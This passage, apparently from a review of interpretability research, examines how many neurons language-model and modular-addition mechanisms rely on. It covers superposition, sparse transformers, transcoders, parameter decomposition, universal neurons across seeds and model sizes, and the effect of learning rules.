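Probabilities exaggerate the redundancy because a probability near 100% barely changes until the model has lost most of its evidence. The log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), show this loss more clearly. Removing the three "mirror" neurons reduces the log-odds from about 6.9 to 2.2, and removing a larger circuit of 20 neurons reduces them to about 0.5, although 62.5% of the probability remains. The prediction may therefore have surplus support from several neurons that are active at once, rather than a backup that switches on when the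 others fail. For example, if two groups each add 6 to log-odds that start at zero, either group alone gives a probability of 99.8%. Each group then scores almost 1 on both measures, although their contributions add up.

The comparison with random neurons is also weak. Removing 11 random neurons left the probability of "eat" almost unchanged, but most neurons in this model are inactive on any given prompt. With ten tokens, five layers and eight active neurons per token in each layer, at most 400 of the 40,960 neurons are active. A random set of 11 would include an active one about a tenth of the time. A better test would draw the random neurons from those active on the prompt. Korznikov and colleagues don't report circuits for the dense model, so we can't tell how much sparsity reduced circuit size.

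### Compressing a sparse layer into a dense one

To study superposition in a model of natural language, Korznikov and colleagues trained a dense layer of 1,024 neurons to produce the same outputs from the same inputs as the Sparse Transformer's middle MLP layer, which has 8,192 neurons. The dense layer matched those outputs closely but not exactly, with a normalised squared error of 0.078.

They then measured which dense neurons were active together with each sparse neuron. For sparse neuron i and dense neuron j, the link is

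a(j | i) = average activation of j on tokens where i is active, divided by the sum of these averages over all dense neurons

A sparse neuron's links to dense neurons add up to 1, and on average about 20 dense neurons account for 80% of that total. In the reverse direction, about 150 sparse neurons account for 80% of a dense neuron's links. For instance, one dense neuron combines four sparse neurons that respond to "own", "they", "together" and "upon" and promote unrelated continuations.

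Each sparse neuron has strong links to about 20 of the 1,024 dense neurons, and each dense neuron has strong links to about 150 of the 8,192 sparse ones. This difference follows from the sizes of the layers, although Korznikov and colleagues consider it a signature of superposition. Both numbers are about 2% of a layer, and if each sparse neuron has 20 links, there are 163,840 links in total, or 160 for each dense neuron. The more informative result is that a sparse neuron's links are concentrated on 2% of the dense layer, which did not happen in a random baseline. In this layer, a feature would correspond to a group of about 20 neurons rather than a population of hundreds.

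The links are only correlations, however. Eight sparse neurons are active at every token, so a dense neuron that responds to one of them will also appear linked to the others. This also affects the paper's finding that sparse neurons that often fire together have similar links. If two sparse neurons always fired on the same tokens, their links would be identical whatever the dense layer had learned, because both averages would cover the same tokens.

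The weights provide better evidence. For each dense neuron, the researchers averaged the input vectors of the sparse neurons linked to it, counting stronger links more, and did the same for the output vectors. These averages had a cosine similarity of about 0.60 with the dense neuron's own vectors, compared with 0.15 after shuffling. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones.) The dense neurons' weights are therefore partly a mixture of the sparse neurons' weights, as superposition predicts. To test whether the dense layer relies on these groups, a researcher would have to remove the roughly 20 dense neurons linked to a sparse neuron and check whether only that sparse neuron's contribution disappears.

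The experiment shows that compressing a sparse layer can produce polysemantic neurons in a model of natural language. Earlier demonstrations used artificial features. The experiment does not show that ordinary dense layers form by such compression, because this dense layer had to imitate a sparse one and so was given sparse features to compress. A dense model that learns directly from text might compute something different. Korznikov and colleagues had such a model, with equal loss and 1,024 neurons per layer, but they did not look for the sparse neurons in it.

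Even the Sparse Transformer has some superposition. The 8,192 neurons in each layer write to a residual stream with only 256 dimensions, so their output vectors must overlap.

### Sparse weights instead of sparse activity

Another way to make a model sparse is to limit its connections rather than its active neurons. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2-style models on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. Each neuron can read from and write to only a few entries of the residual stream, which makes it harder to spread a concept over many units. They also limited activity mildly, allowing one in four activations to be nonzero.

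The models were tested on 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, a pruning algorithm searched for the smallest circuit that kept the loss at 0.15. It could delete neurons, attention channels, and individual reads from and writes to the residual stream, replacing each with its average activation. At any loss, the circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than those in a dense model that predicted code equally well. Removing the circuits severely impaired performance, so they were necessary as well as sufficient.

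The circuit for closing a string has 12 nodes and 9 connections. Two MLP neurons in the first layer respond to the opening quotation mark. One detects a mark of either type, while the other's signal is positive for a double mark and negative for a single mark. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the mark and copies the second to the end of the string, where it determines which closing mark the model predicts. If this description is complete, each of the two neurons is a bottleneck for the task.

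Another circuit counts how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over the preceding text. Gao and colleagues predicted that a long list would dilute the average and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets. The unpruned model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. Correctly predicting a failure on new inputs is stronger evidence for the circuit than a good score on the original task.

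The circuits for more complex tasks are less clear. A concept is often spread across several nodes that also have other functions, though much less than in dense models. Gao and colleagues suggest that a small amount of superposition may be useful to a network even when its weights are sparse.

In *Weight Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (2026), Jacob Drori replicated the main results but found that the pruned circuits can misrepresent the model. A circuit may behave very differently from the full model on inputs that differ slightly from those used for pruning. This can happen because the pruning algorithm favors small circuits that solve the task, whether or not the full model solves it the same way.

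Forcing weights to be sparse during training is also different from removing some of them afterwards. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) examined a vision transformer after researchers had removed up to 90% of its weights. With 70% removed, the circuits for recognising different kinds of image were up to 3.75 percentage points larger. The network had learned its mechanisms while dense, and removing weights did not reorganise those mechanisms into smaller ones.

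These experiments show that a transformer can perform simple tasks with a few units, so dense mechanisms are not inevitable. They provide less evidence about ordinary models, which aren't trained to be sparse. To connect the two, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model together with "bridges" that translate its activations into those of an existing dense model. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change, the dense model became much more likely to write the other mark. The dense model can therefore use the translated signal, though this doesn't show how many of its own neurons normally carry it. The approach would also be hard to scale up, because sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense ones of similar ability.

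### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

Most researchers want to understand models that already exist. A sparse autoencoder takes an activation vector x from such a model, converts it into a longer list z in which most numbers are zero, and tries to restore x:

z = f(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

Here f is an activation function such as ReLU. Training minimises the squared error |x − x̂|² and either penalises activity in z or limits the number of active entries. Each entry of z is a learned feature, and the corresponding column of W_dec is its direction. If the network stores more features than it has dimensions, each should ideally get its own entry in z.

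A transcoder has the same form, but it is trained to predict an MLP layer's output from the layer's input. It therefore replaces the layer's computation instead of just describing the result. With either method, a mechanism that involves hundreds of neurons may involve only a few learned features.

The difficulty is knowing whether these features are the network's own. The Sparse Transformer offers a test, because each MLP output is by construction a sum of eight known vectors. Korznikov and colleagues trained both methods on one layer with the correct settings of 8,192 features and eight active at a time. For each neuron's output vector, they found the most similar learned direction. The average cosine similarity was 0.709 for the transcoder and 0.465 for the autoencoder. By my reckoning of chance alone,

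 8,192 random directions would give about 0.24. Both methods therefore found real structure, but even the transcoder was far from recovering the neurons exactly.

A transcoder can also produce the right outputs by a different method from the original layer. A note in Anthropic's online series Transformer Circuits Thread constructs examples of this with a network that computes absolute values. For instance, if one input appeared very often in the training data, a transcoder could use fewer active features by having one feature just for that input, although the network has no unit just for that input.

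In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) asked whether the usual tests would detect such failures. They first created artificial activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time and some features much more common than others. Four kinds of autoencoder each explained about 71% of the variance. Three recovered only 7 to 9% of the features, almost all of them common, and the fourth recovered 43%.

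They then trained autoencoders on Gemma 2 2B while keeping some parts random. In the most successful version, each feature's direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. These autoencoders scored close to fully trained ones on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), on detecting concepts with a single feature (0.69 against 0.72) and on changing specific facts in the model's answers (0.73 against 0.72).

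High scores on these tests therefore do not show that an autoencoder has found the model's own features. Among tens of thousands of features, some will match almost any concept by chance, which is also a problem when screening neurons. But the results do not show that the features are not real. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have changed considerably, and autoencoders with completely fixed random directions did worse at reconstruction and at changing facts. Korznikov and colleagues say they are criticizing the tests, not passing judgment on autoencoders, and they did not test transcoders.

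### Transcoder features that are neurons

In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) found that many transcoder features closely match individual neurons. We would expect learned features to differ from neurons if they were better units. The researchers examined 13 transcoders for models with 1 to 27 billion parameters and called a feature a "neuron feature" if both its input and output directions closely matched those of the same neuron. The required cosine similarity was usually 0.6 or 0.7.

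In late layers, neuron features accounted for over half of all feature activity. They made up a smaller share of the features because they were active more than ten times as often as the others. They were much rarer in early layers. Their share of activity also depends on how researchers train the transcoder. In transcoders that Shabalin and Piotrowski trained themselves for one late layer of Gemma 3 4B, neuron features accounted for only 13 to 25% of activity.

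The remaining features recurred less reliably across training runs. When the researchers trained two 32,000-feature transcoders from different random starting points, about 9,800 features appeared in both, of which 7,600 were neuron features. With a million features, only about 22,000 appeared in both, and just under half were neuron features.

Shabalin and Piotrowski also compared how the outputs of the transcoder and the MLP layer respond to small changes in the input. The similarity was about 0.3 for the whole transcoder, about the same for just the features that copy neurons, and about 0.05 for all the other features together. Most of the transcoder's agreement with the layer's local behaviour therefore came from the features that copy neurons. But a similarity of 0.3 is low, and the test covers only small changes.

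The 28 addition neurons in Llama 3.1 8B also have matching transcoder features. Removing the contributions of these features reduced accuracy from 94.3% to 30.6%. For this task, switching to a transcoder mostly identifies the same neurons.

Transcoders do better than neurons on narrower concepts. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for units that detect 1,500 specific two-word phrases. The best neurons had a high average AUROC of 0.988, but their strongest activations were almost never on the phrase, while the best transcoder feature responded most strongly to the phrase in 75.6% of cases. A neuron can therefore pass a selectivity screen for a concept while responding more strongly to something else.

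Ordinary neurons were about as interpretable as transcoder features at their strongest activations, but less interpretable across their full range of activations. This difference may also explain part of the Sparse Transformer's advantage over dense models, because GPT-4o-mini described each neuron from its strongest activations and then had to classify weaker ones too.

How a transcoder is initialized can change whether neurons appear to be the right units. When Shabalin and Piotrowski started each feature near a neuron's input direction instead of a random one, the share of features with a similarity above 0.5 to a neuron after training rose from 11% to 92%. The transcoder reached the same loss as with random starting directions, but faster. Two equally accurate transcoders can therefore suggest very different units, so we cannot determine from accuracy alone which ones the model uses.

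### Interference between weights

Even perfect features would not make a mechanism easy to read, because features communicate through a residual stream that is too narrow to keep them apart. Turner, Wu and Batson measured the consequences in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (2026). Their model has one layer, 1,024 MLP neurons and 2.9 million parameters. They replaced the MLP layer with a transcoder of 4,096 features, then calculated the direct effect of every token, position and feature on the others and on the logits. They call these effects virtual weights. The virtual weight from an input token to a possible next token, for example, is

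v = e · u

where e is the vector that the input token adds to the stream and u is the direction from which the model reads the next token's logit. The stream has 256 dimensions and there are 4,096 tokens, so many of these vectors overlap even when the tokens have nothing to do with each other.

The largest virtual weight from the token "IN" to a next token promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data, so the weight can only make predictions worse. Turner and colleagues call it an interference weight, a useless or harmful connection that exists because of overlap.

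To identify such weights, they measured two quantities. A weight's helpfulness is the increase in loss when they remove it, so a harmful weight has a negative value. Its effectiveness is how much it changes the model's predictions, for better or worse:

effectiveness = ½ · average of Var_p(a)

Here a lists the amount the weight adds to each logit, and the variance counts each token in proportion to its predicted probability p. Suppose a weight adds 3 to one token's logit. If that token has a probability of 30%, the effectiveness on that input is about 0.95. If the probability is 0.01%, it is only about 0.0005, because the token remains very unlikely. A large weight can therefore have almost no effect, as with "utions".

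The model has about 331 million virtual weights, over 100 times its number of parameters. Removing the least effective 70% raised the loss by only 0.01, from roughly 3.3, and removing 85% raised it by 0.07. Most connections are therefore dispensable, but the remaining 15% still number about 50 million.

Removing all the interference would not make the model sparse. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6% were helpful on average, although many had effects too small to distinguish from zero. Turner and colleagues estimate that 2.4% of the weights provide 90% of the total benefit, but this is still about 8 million weights, nearly three times the number of parameters in the original model. They conclude that the model is dense in these units and that other units might make it sparser.

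### Splitting the weights into parts

Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, look for such units in the weights themselves. They trained a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters and 3,072 neurons per MLP layer, then split each weight matrix into a sum of simple parts:

W = Σ_c U_c V_cᵀ + Δ

Each part, or subcomponent, measures how strongly its input points in the direction V_c and writes the vector U_c in proportion. Δ is whatever the subcomponents leave out, and training keeps it small. A subcomponent of W_in can feed many neurons, so a computation that involves thousands of neurons could still be a single subcomponent.

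A second network estimates each subcomponent's importance at each token, from 0 to 1. Training pushes these values down while requiring the model to preserve its predictions when unimportant subcomponents are removed. This must hold for every combination of full and partial removals, including those that an adversarial search selects to change the predictions most.

This requirement prevents a mistake that we would miss if we only removed all the supposedly unimportant parts together. Suppose two parts add 3 and −3 to the same logit. Removing both leaves the logit unchanged, so they look unimportant, but removing either one alone shifts it by 3. Braun and colleagues' method counts both as important.

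The method could use up to 38,912 subcomponents but used only 9,972, and on average 205 of these were important at each token. Doubling or quadrupling the limit did not increase the number used, whereas larger transcoders kept splitting their features into narrower ones. Many subcomponents also had recognisable roles, such as responding to "and", "or" and "but".

It is less clear how well 205 parts reproduce the model. The original model has a loss of 2.71, and all the subcomponents together have a loss of 2.72. Keeping only the important ones raises the loss to between 2.94 and 3.02, depending on how the researchers apply the importance values. The original model reached that range after 8 to 12% of its training, so the parts the method labels unimportant still make a noticeable difference.

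The predictions also fail under a long adversarial search. The divergence from the original predictions (zero if they are identical) was 0.83 after 20 search steps and 25.3 after 160. This means that some combinations of supposedly unimportant parts can destroy the model's behaviour, although Braun and colleagues argue that complete robustness would not necessarily be desirable.

The method gave a better trade-off between the number of active parts and the loss than transcoders trained in the usual way. This advantage disappeared when both methods had the same training objective, although the method then performed better than the transcoders when tested on a different objective.

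Importance values can still hide redundancy. If the output is max(a, b) and both parts supply 1, the method can label the first important and the second unimportant. It then tests only removals that leave the first part in place, so the output stays at 1. A researcher would have to remove the first part to discover that the second can do the same job.

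## Comparing seeds, training stages and model sizes

Most of the studies described so far examined a single trained copy of each model, and that copy may be unusual. Training starts from random weights, so a second copy with the same architecture and data will have different neurons. Training settings also affect what a network learns. McCracken and colleagues note that a network can learn modular addition with a single frequency, but this is rare and happens only at the edge of the range of settings they searched. A researcher who trained only that network could wrongly conclude that one frequency is normal.

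If a pattern, such as a bottleneck neuron, appears in a fraction f of training runs, the probability that n runs all show it is fⁿ. If we rule out values of f that make the observed result less than 5% likely, a pattern found in the only run examined could still appear in as few as 5% of runs. A pattern found in five runs out of five could appear in as few as 55%.

Comparing several copies also shows which properties are stable. In Nanda and colleagues' addition networks, for example, the number of key frequencies varied much less across copies than the frequencies themselves.

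### Matching neurons by their activity

To compare two copies neuron by neuron, a researcher has to decide which neurons correspond, and their index numbers don't help. Swapping neurons 1 and 2 of a layer, along with their input vectors, biases and output vectors, doesn't change the layer's output, because that output is a sum over neurons. Nothing in training therefore ties a neuron with a particular role to a particular index.

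Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, matched neurons by their activity instead. For both a small and a medium GPT-2 architecture, they took five copies trained from different random seeds and ran 100 million tokens through each. They then correlated every neuron in one copy with every neuron in the other four. A neuron's score, averaged over the four other copies, is

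excess correlation = highest correlation with any neuron − highest correlation with any random mixture of neurons

The second term is a baseline. The highest of tens of thousands of correlations will be fairly high by chance, so the baseline is also the highest of many correlations.

Gurnee and colleagues called a neuron universal if its excess correlation was above 0.5, although they say that no threshold is principled. In the medium GPT-2, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (about 1.3%) were universal. The figure was 1.26% for Pythia-160M, a model from another family, and 4.16% for the small GPT-2. Pythia-160M and the small GPT-2 have the same number of neurons, so neuron count can't explain the difference between them.

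The universal neurons usually had clear interpretations. For example, one responds when the previous token contains a comma, and another lowers the probability of numbers between 1700 and 2050, which are usually years. Universal neurons tend to be inactive most of the time and occasionally very active, and they have larger weights than other neurons in their layer.

The remaining 96 to 99% of neurons may still have something in common across copies. Suppose that in each of two copies, a feature accounts for a tenth of the variation in 100 neurons, and everything else those neurons respond to is unrelated. Any neuron in the first copy then has a correlation of only 0.1 with any neuron in the second, but the sums of the 100 activations in each copy have a correlation of 0.92. Both copies contain the same dense population, and matching single neurons would miss it. For two neurons to reach a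 correlation of 0.5 in this example, the feature would have to account for half of the variation in each. Matching therefore favours neurons that are mostly dedicated to one feature, and the share of universal neurons doesn't measure how many mechanisms are distributed.

A separate study with a similar title, *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025), followed five GPT-2 models through training. Universal neurons appeared early and became more common, especially in deeper layers, and over 80% were still universal at later stages. A list made partway through training would therefore remain largely valid, although the importance of selected neurons can still change, as it did in Wilam's code model. In the GPT-2 study, removing universal neurons significantly increased the loss. Since these neurons tend to have large weights, a fair control would be to remove other neurons from the same layers with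 equally large weights.

### Shared neurons become more selective in larger models

*Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (Dravid, Bahri and colleagues, 2026) measured how the number of shared neurons changes with model size. The study compared similarly sized models from different families (Pythia, GPT-2, OPT and Qwen2.5), at sizes from roughly 100 million to 30 billion parameters. These families differ in more than their random seeds, so a neuron that recurs across them is less likely to depend on one training setup.

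The researchers ran about 10 million tokens of the same text through each pair of models. Since the models split text into tokens differently, they compared average activations over stretches of text whose boundaries both models share. Two neurons match, and are called Rosetta neurons, if each has its highest correlation with the other. This rule sets no minimum correlation, so the counts are not comparable with those of Gurnee and colleagues. Untrained networks produced few matches, and the number did not grow systematically with model size.

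In trained language models, the number of Rosetta neurons grew roughly as

number = c · N^α

where N is the average number of neurons in the two models and α was between about 0.5 and 0.7. The models ranged from about 40,000 to 2 million neurons. With α = 0.6, a model with 50 times as many neurons has about 10 times as many Rosetta neurons, but their share of the total falls to about a fifth of what it was.

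Dravid and colleagues also found that Rosetta neurons are more selective in larger models, while other neurons are not. Their main measure of selectivity is based on a neuron's output rather than the inputs it responds to. They compared each neuron's output vector with the direction for every token in the vocabulary and measured how strongly the similarities were concentrated on a few tokens. In Pythia, the average concentration rose with model size for Rosetta neurons, but fell slightly and stayed near zero for the others.

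The strongest activations of Rosetta neurons were more often on code and mathematics in larger Pythia models than in smaller ones, although all the Pythia models had the same training data. One Rosetta neuron in the 6.9-billion-parameter model responded to the programming language JavaScript. When the researchers used its activation to pick JavaScript functions out of a collection in several languages, they got an F1 score of 0.98. (F1 combines the share of selected functions that are JavaScript with the share of JavaScript functions selected, and 1 is perfect.) Another neuron that responded to JavaScript but had no match in the other model scored 0.09, little better than random selection at 0.06. This test compares only two neurons and doesn't show whether Pythia relies on either.

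Dravid and colleagues explain both trends with a model of superposition. Features compete for a limited number of neurons, and the feature with rank r has importance r^(−β), where β is above 1. Its isolation, s_r, measures how far it dominates the neuron that represents it best. The network chooses the isolations that maximise

Σ r^(−β) log(1 + s_r), subject to Σ s_r ≤ κN

where κ is a constant. The logarithm means that isolating a feature brings diminishing returns. The best allocation is

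s_r = (r_0/r)^β − 1

for features ranked above a cut-off r_0, and zero for the rest. To see what happens as the network grows, take β = 2. If κN is 10,000, the cut-off comes at about rank 101. Four times as many neurons move it only to rank 201, while the isolation of feature 50 rises from 3.1 to 15.2. The larger network therefore has more isolated features, but fewer per neuron, and the features that were already isolated become cleaner.

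In this model, α equals 1/β, so the measured values of α correspond to a β between about 1.4 and 2. Because one can choose β to fit the growth in numbers, the rise in selectivity is better evidence for the theory. The theory also assumes that networks of every size rely on superposition, so its success would not show that they do.

### The failed replication in larger GPT-2 models

In GPT-2 Small, neuron 2123, the "exception handler", fires much less often as more of the seven consensus neurons fire. Balogh looked for this pattern in two larger models and did not find it. In layer 11 of GPT-2 Medium, neuron 2123 fired on about 2% of tokens regardless of the other seven. In the last layer of GPT-2 Large, its firing rate rose from 1.6% when none of the seven fired to 10.1% when three did. Balogh describes this as a much weaker version of the pattern, but it goes in the opposite direction.

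We can learn almost nothing about larger models from these results, because Balogh tested neurons with the same index numbers as the ones he studied in GPT-2 Small. He acknowledges that they are different neurons and leaves the search for each model's own exception handler to future work. He probably also looked in the wrong layer of GPT-2 Medium. He tested layer 11 of 24, but his second paper predicts that in deeper models the pattern will appear in the last MLP layer, where the model can make its final adjustment to the prediction.

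A better test would rank all the neurons in the last layer by how differently they fire on nearly linear and highly nonlinear tokens, as Balogh did for GPT-2 Small, then check the result on new text. Running this test on separately trained copies of GPT-2 Small would also be useful, because Balogh studied only OpenAI's original and we don't know whether the pattern is typical even of that architecture.

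Balogh offers a capacity hypothesis for why the pattern might disappear in larger models. He proposes that a layer of 3,072 neurons is too narrow for a smooth solution, so training forces it into sharp switching. GPT-2 Medium and Large have 4,096 and 5,120 neurons per layer, which may be enough to avoid this. He suggests testing narrower versions of GPT-2, where the pattern should be stronger if he is right, and pruning a larger model, which should bring the pattern back.

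Both tests would be more informative than comparing the released models, which differ in several ways at once. The larger models have more layers and a wider residual stream. All three models have four MLP neurons per residual stream dimension, so relative to the stream, GPT-2 Small's MLP layers are as wide as those of the larger models.

### The learning rule changes how many neurons take part

In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) varied the learning rule and the width separately. Their main networks are fully connected ReLU networks rather than transformers. They have two hidden layers of 256 neurons and were trained to add modulo 31.

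The researchers first compared ordinary training, using backpropagation and the Adam optimiser, with deep feedback control. In the latter, a controller pushes the network's output towards the correct answer, and each layer learns from the resulting change in its activity. Both kinds of network learned the same general wave-based algorithm. The ordinary networks needed an average of 6.7 input frequencies to recover 95% of their full test accuracy, and those trained with deep feedback control needed 9.3.

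These numbers are counts of frequencies. Sager and colleagues counted neurons separately, using the formula for the effective number of contributors and taking the length of each neuron's output vector as its contribution. In the first hidden layer, they found about 154 effective neurons out of 256 with ordinary training and about 235 with deep feedback control.

To find the cause, the researchers changed only one part of ordinary training, rescaling the gradients at each step so that every neuron's input weights received a gradient of the same length. This raised the effective number to 254, while test accuracy fell from 99.8% to 97.6%. Neurons with small gradients gradually drop out because they cannot counteract weight decay, which constantly shrinks the weights. Adjusting each neuron's weight decay instead of its gradient had the same effect. When the researchers equalised the gradients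 but kept each neuron's original ratio of gradient to decay, the neurons still dropped out.

Output vectors measure a neuron's contribution only indirectly. Sager and colleagues also removed each neuron in turn and measured the change in the correct answer's logit. By this measure, the effective number of neurons rose from about 108 in the ordinary networks to 205 in the equalised ones. Both numbers are lower than those based on output vectors, but the learning rule still has a large effect. Even the ordinary networks did not depend on just one neuron in this layer. Repeatedly removing the neuron whose loss did the most damage brought their accuracy below 50% after 23 removals, compared with 61 for the equalised networks.

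The number of neurons involved also depends on the stage of training. In ordinary training, nearly all 256 neurons took part when the network first fitted its training examples. By the time it could solve 95% of the test examples, the effective number had fallen to between about 150 and 170. The final number varied little between random seeds, with a standard deviation of about five neurons.

Width had an even larger effect on the share of neurons that took part.

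| Neurons in layer | Effective number, ordinary training | Effective number, equalised gradients |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 30 | 31 |
| 128 | 101 | 127 |
| 512 | 205 | 509 |
| 2,048 | 332 | 2,046 |

Narrow layers used almost all their neurons, while wide ones left most of their capacity unused. This is some evidence against the idea that narrow layers force a network to rely on a few neurons. It doesn't refute Balogh's hypothesis, which concerns how sharply neurons switch on and off.

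Sager and colleagues also trained transformers. With the architecture that Nanda and colleagues used, the effective number of neurons was about 489 of 512, whether or not they equalised the gradients. This agrees with the earlier finding that many neurons take part in that network. In a transformer with 4,096 MLP neurons, trained to add modulo 31, equalising the gradients raised the effective number from 61% to 99% of the neurons. Even 61% is about 2,500 neurons, more than the 489 found with the first architecture.

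### What we can say about larger models

A difference between two language models may come from their training rather than their size. Sager and colleagues trained a 30-million-parameter transformer on TinyStories with two versions of Adam that apply weight decay differently. With AdamW, 0.9% of the MLP neurons ended up with very small output vectors, compared with 24% with the other version. These figures cover entire layers, so they do not measure how many neurons a particular behaviour uses.

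The growth in Rosetta neurons is the best evidence here about model size, because it holds across several model families. It suggests that a screen of a larger model will find more highly selective neurons, although they will make up a smaller share of the total. Dravid and colleagues studied only models that had not been trained to follow instructions or hold conversations, so the trend may differ in chatbots. The trend also doesn't show whether behaviours become more localised as models grow, because a larger model could have thousands of highly selective neurons and still rely on a dense population of other neurons for a given task.

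To find out, researchers would have to measure faithfulness and completeness for the same behaviour at several model sizes, with several copies of each. Suppose the number of neurons a behaviour needs has a standard deviation of 20% between copies. With one copy at each of two sizes, a difference of up to about 55% could easily be due to chance. Five copies at each size would reduce that threshold to about 25%.
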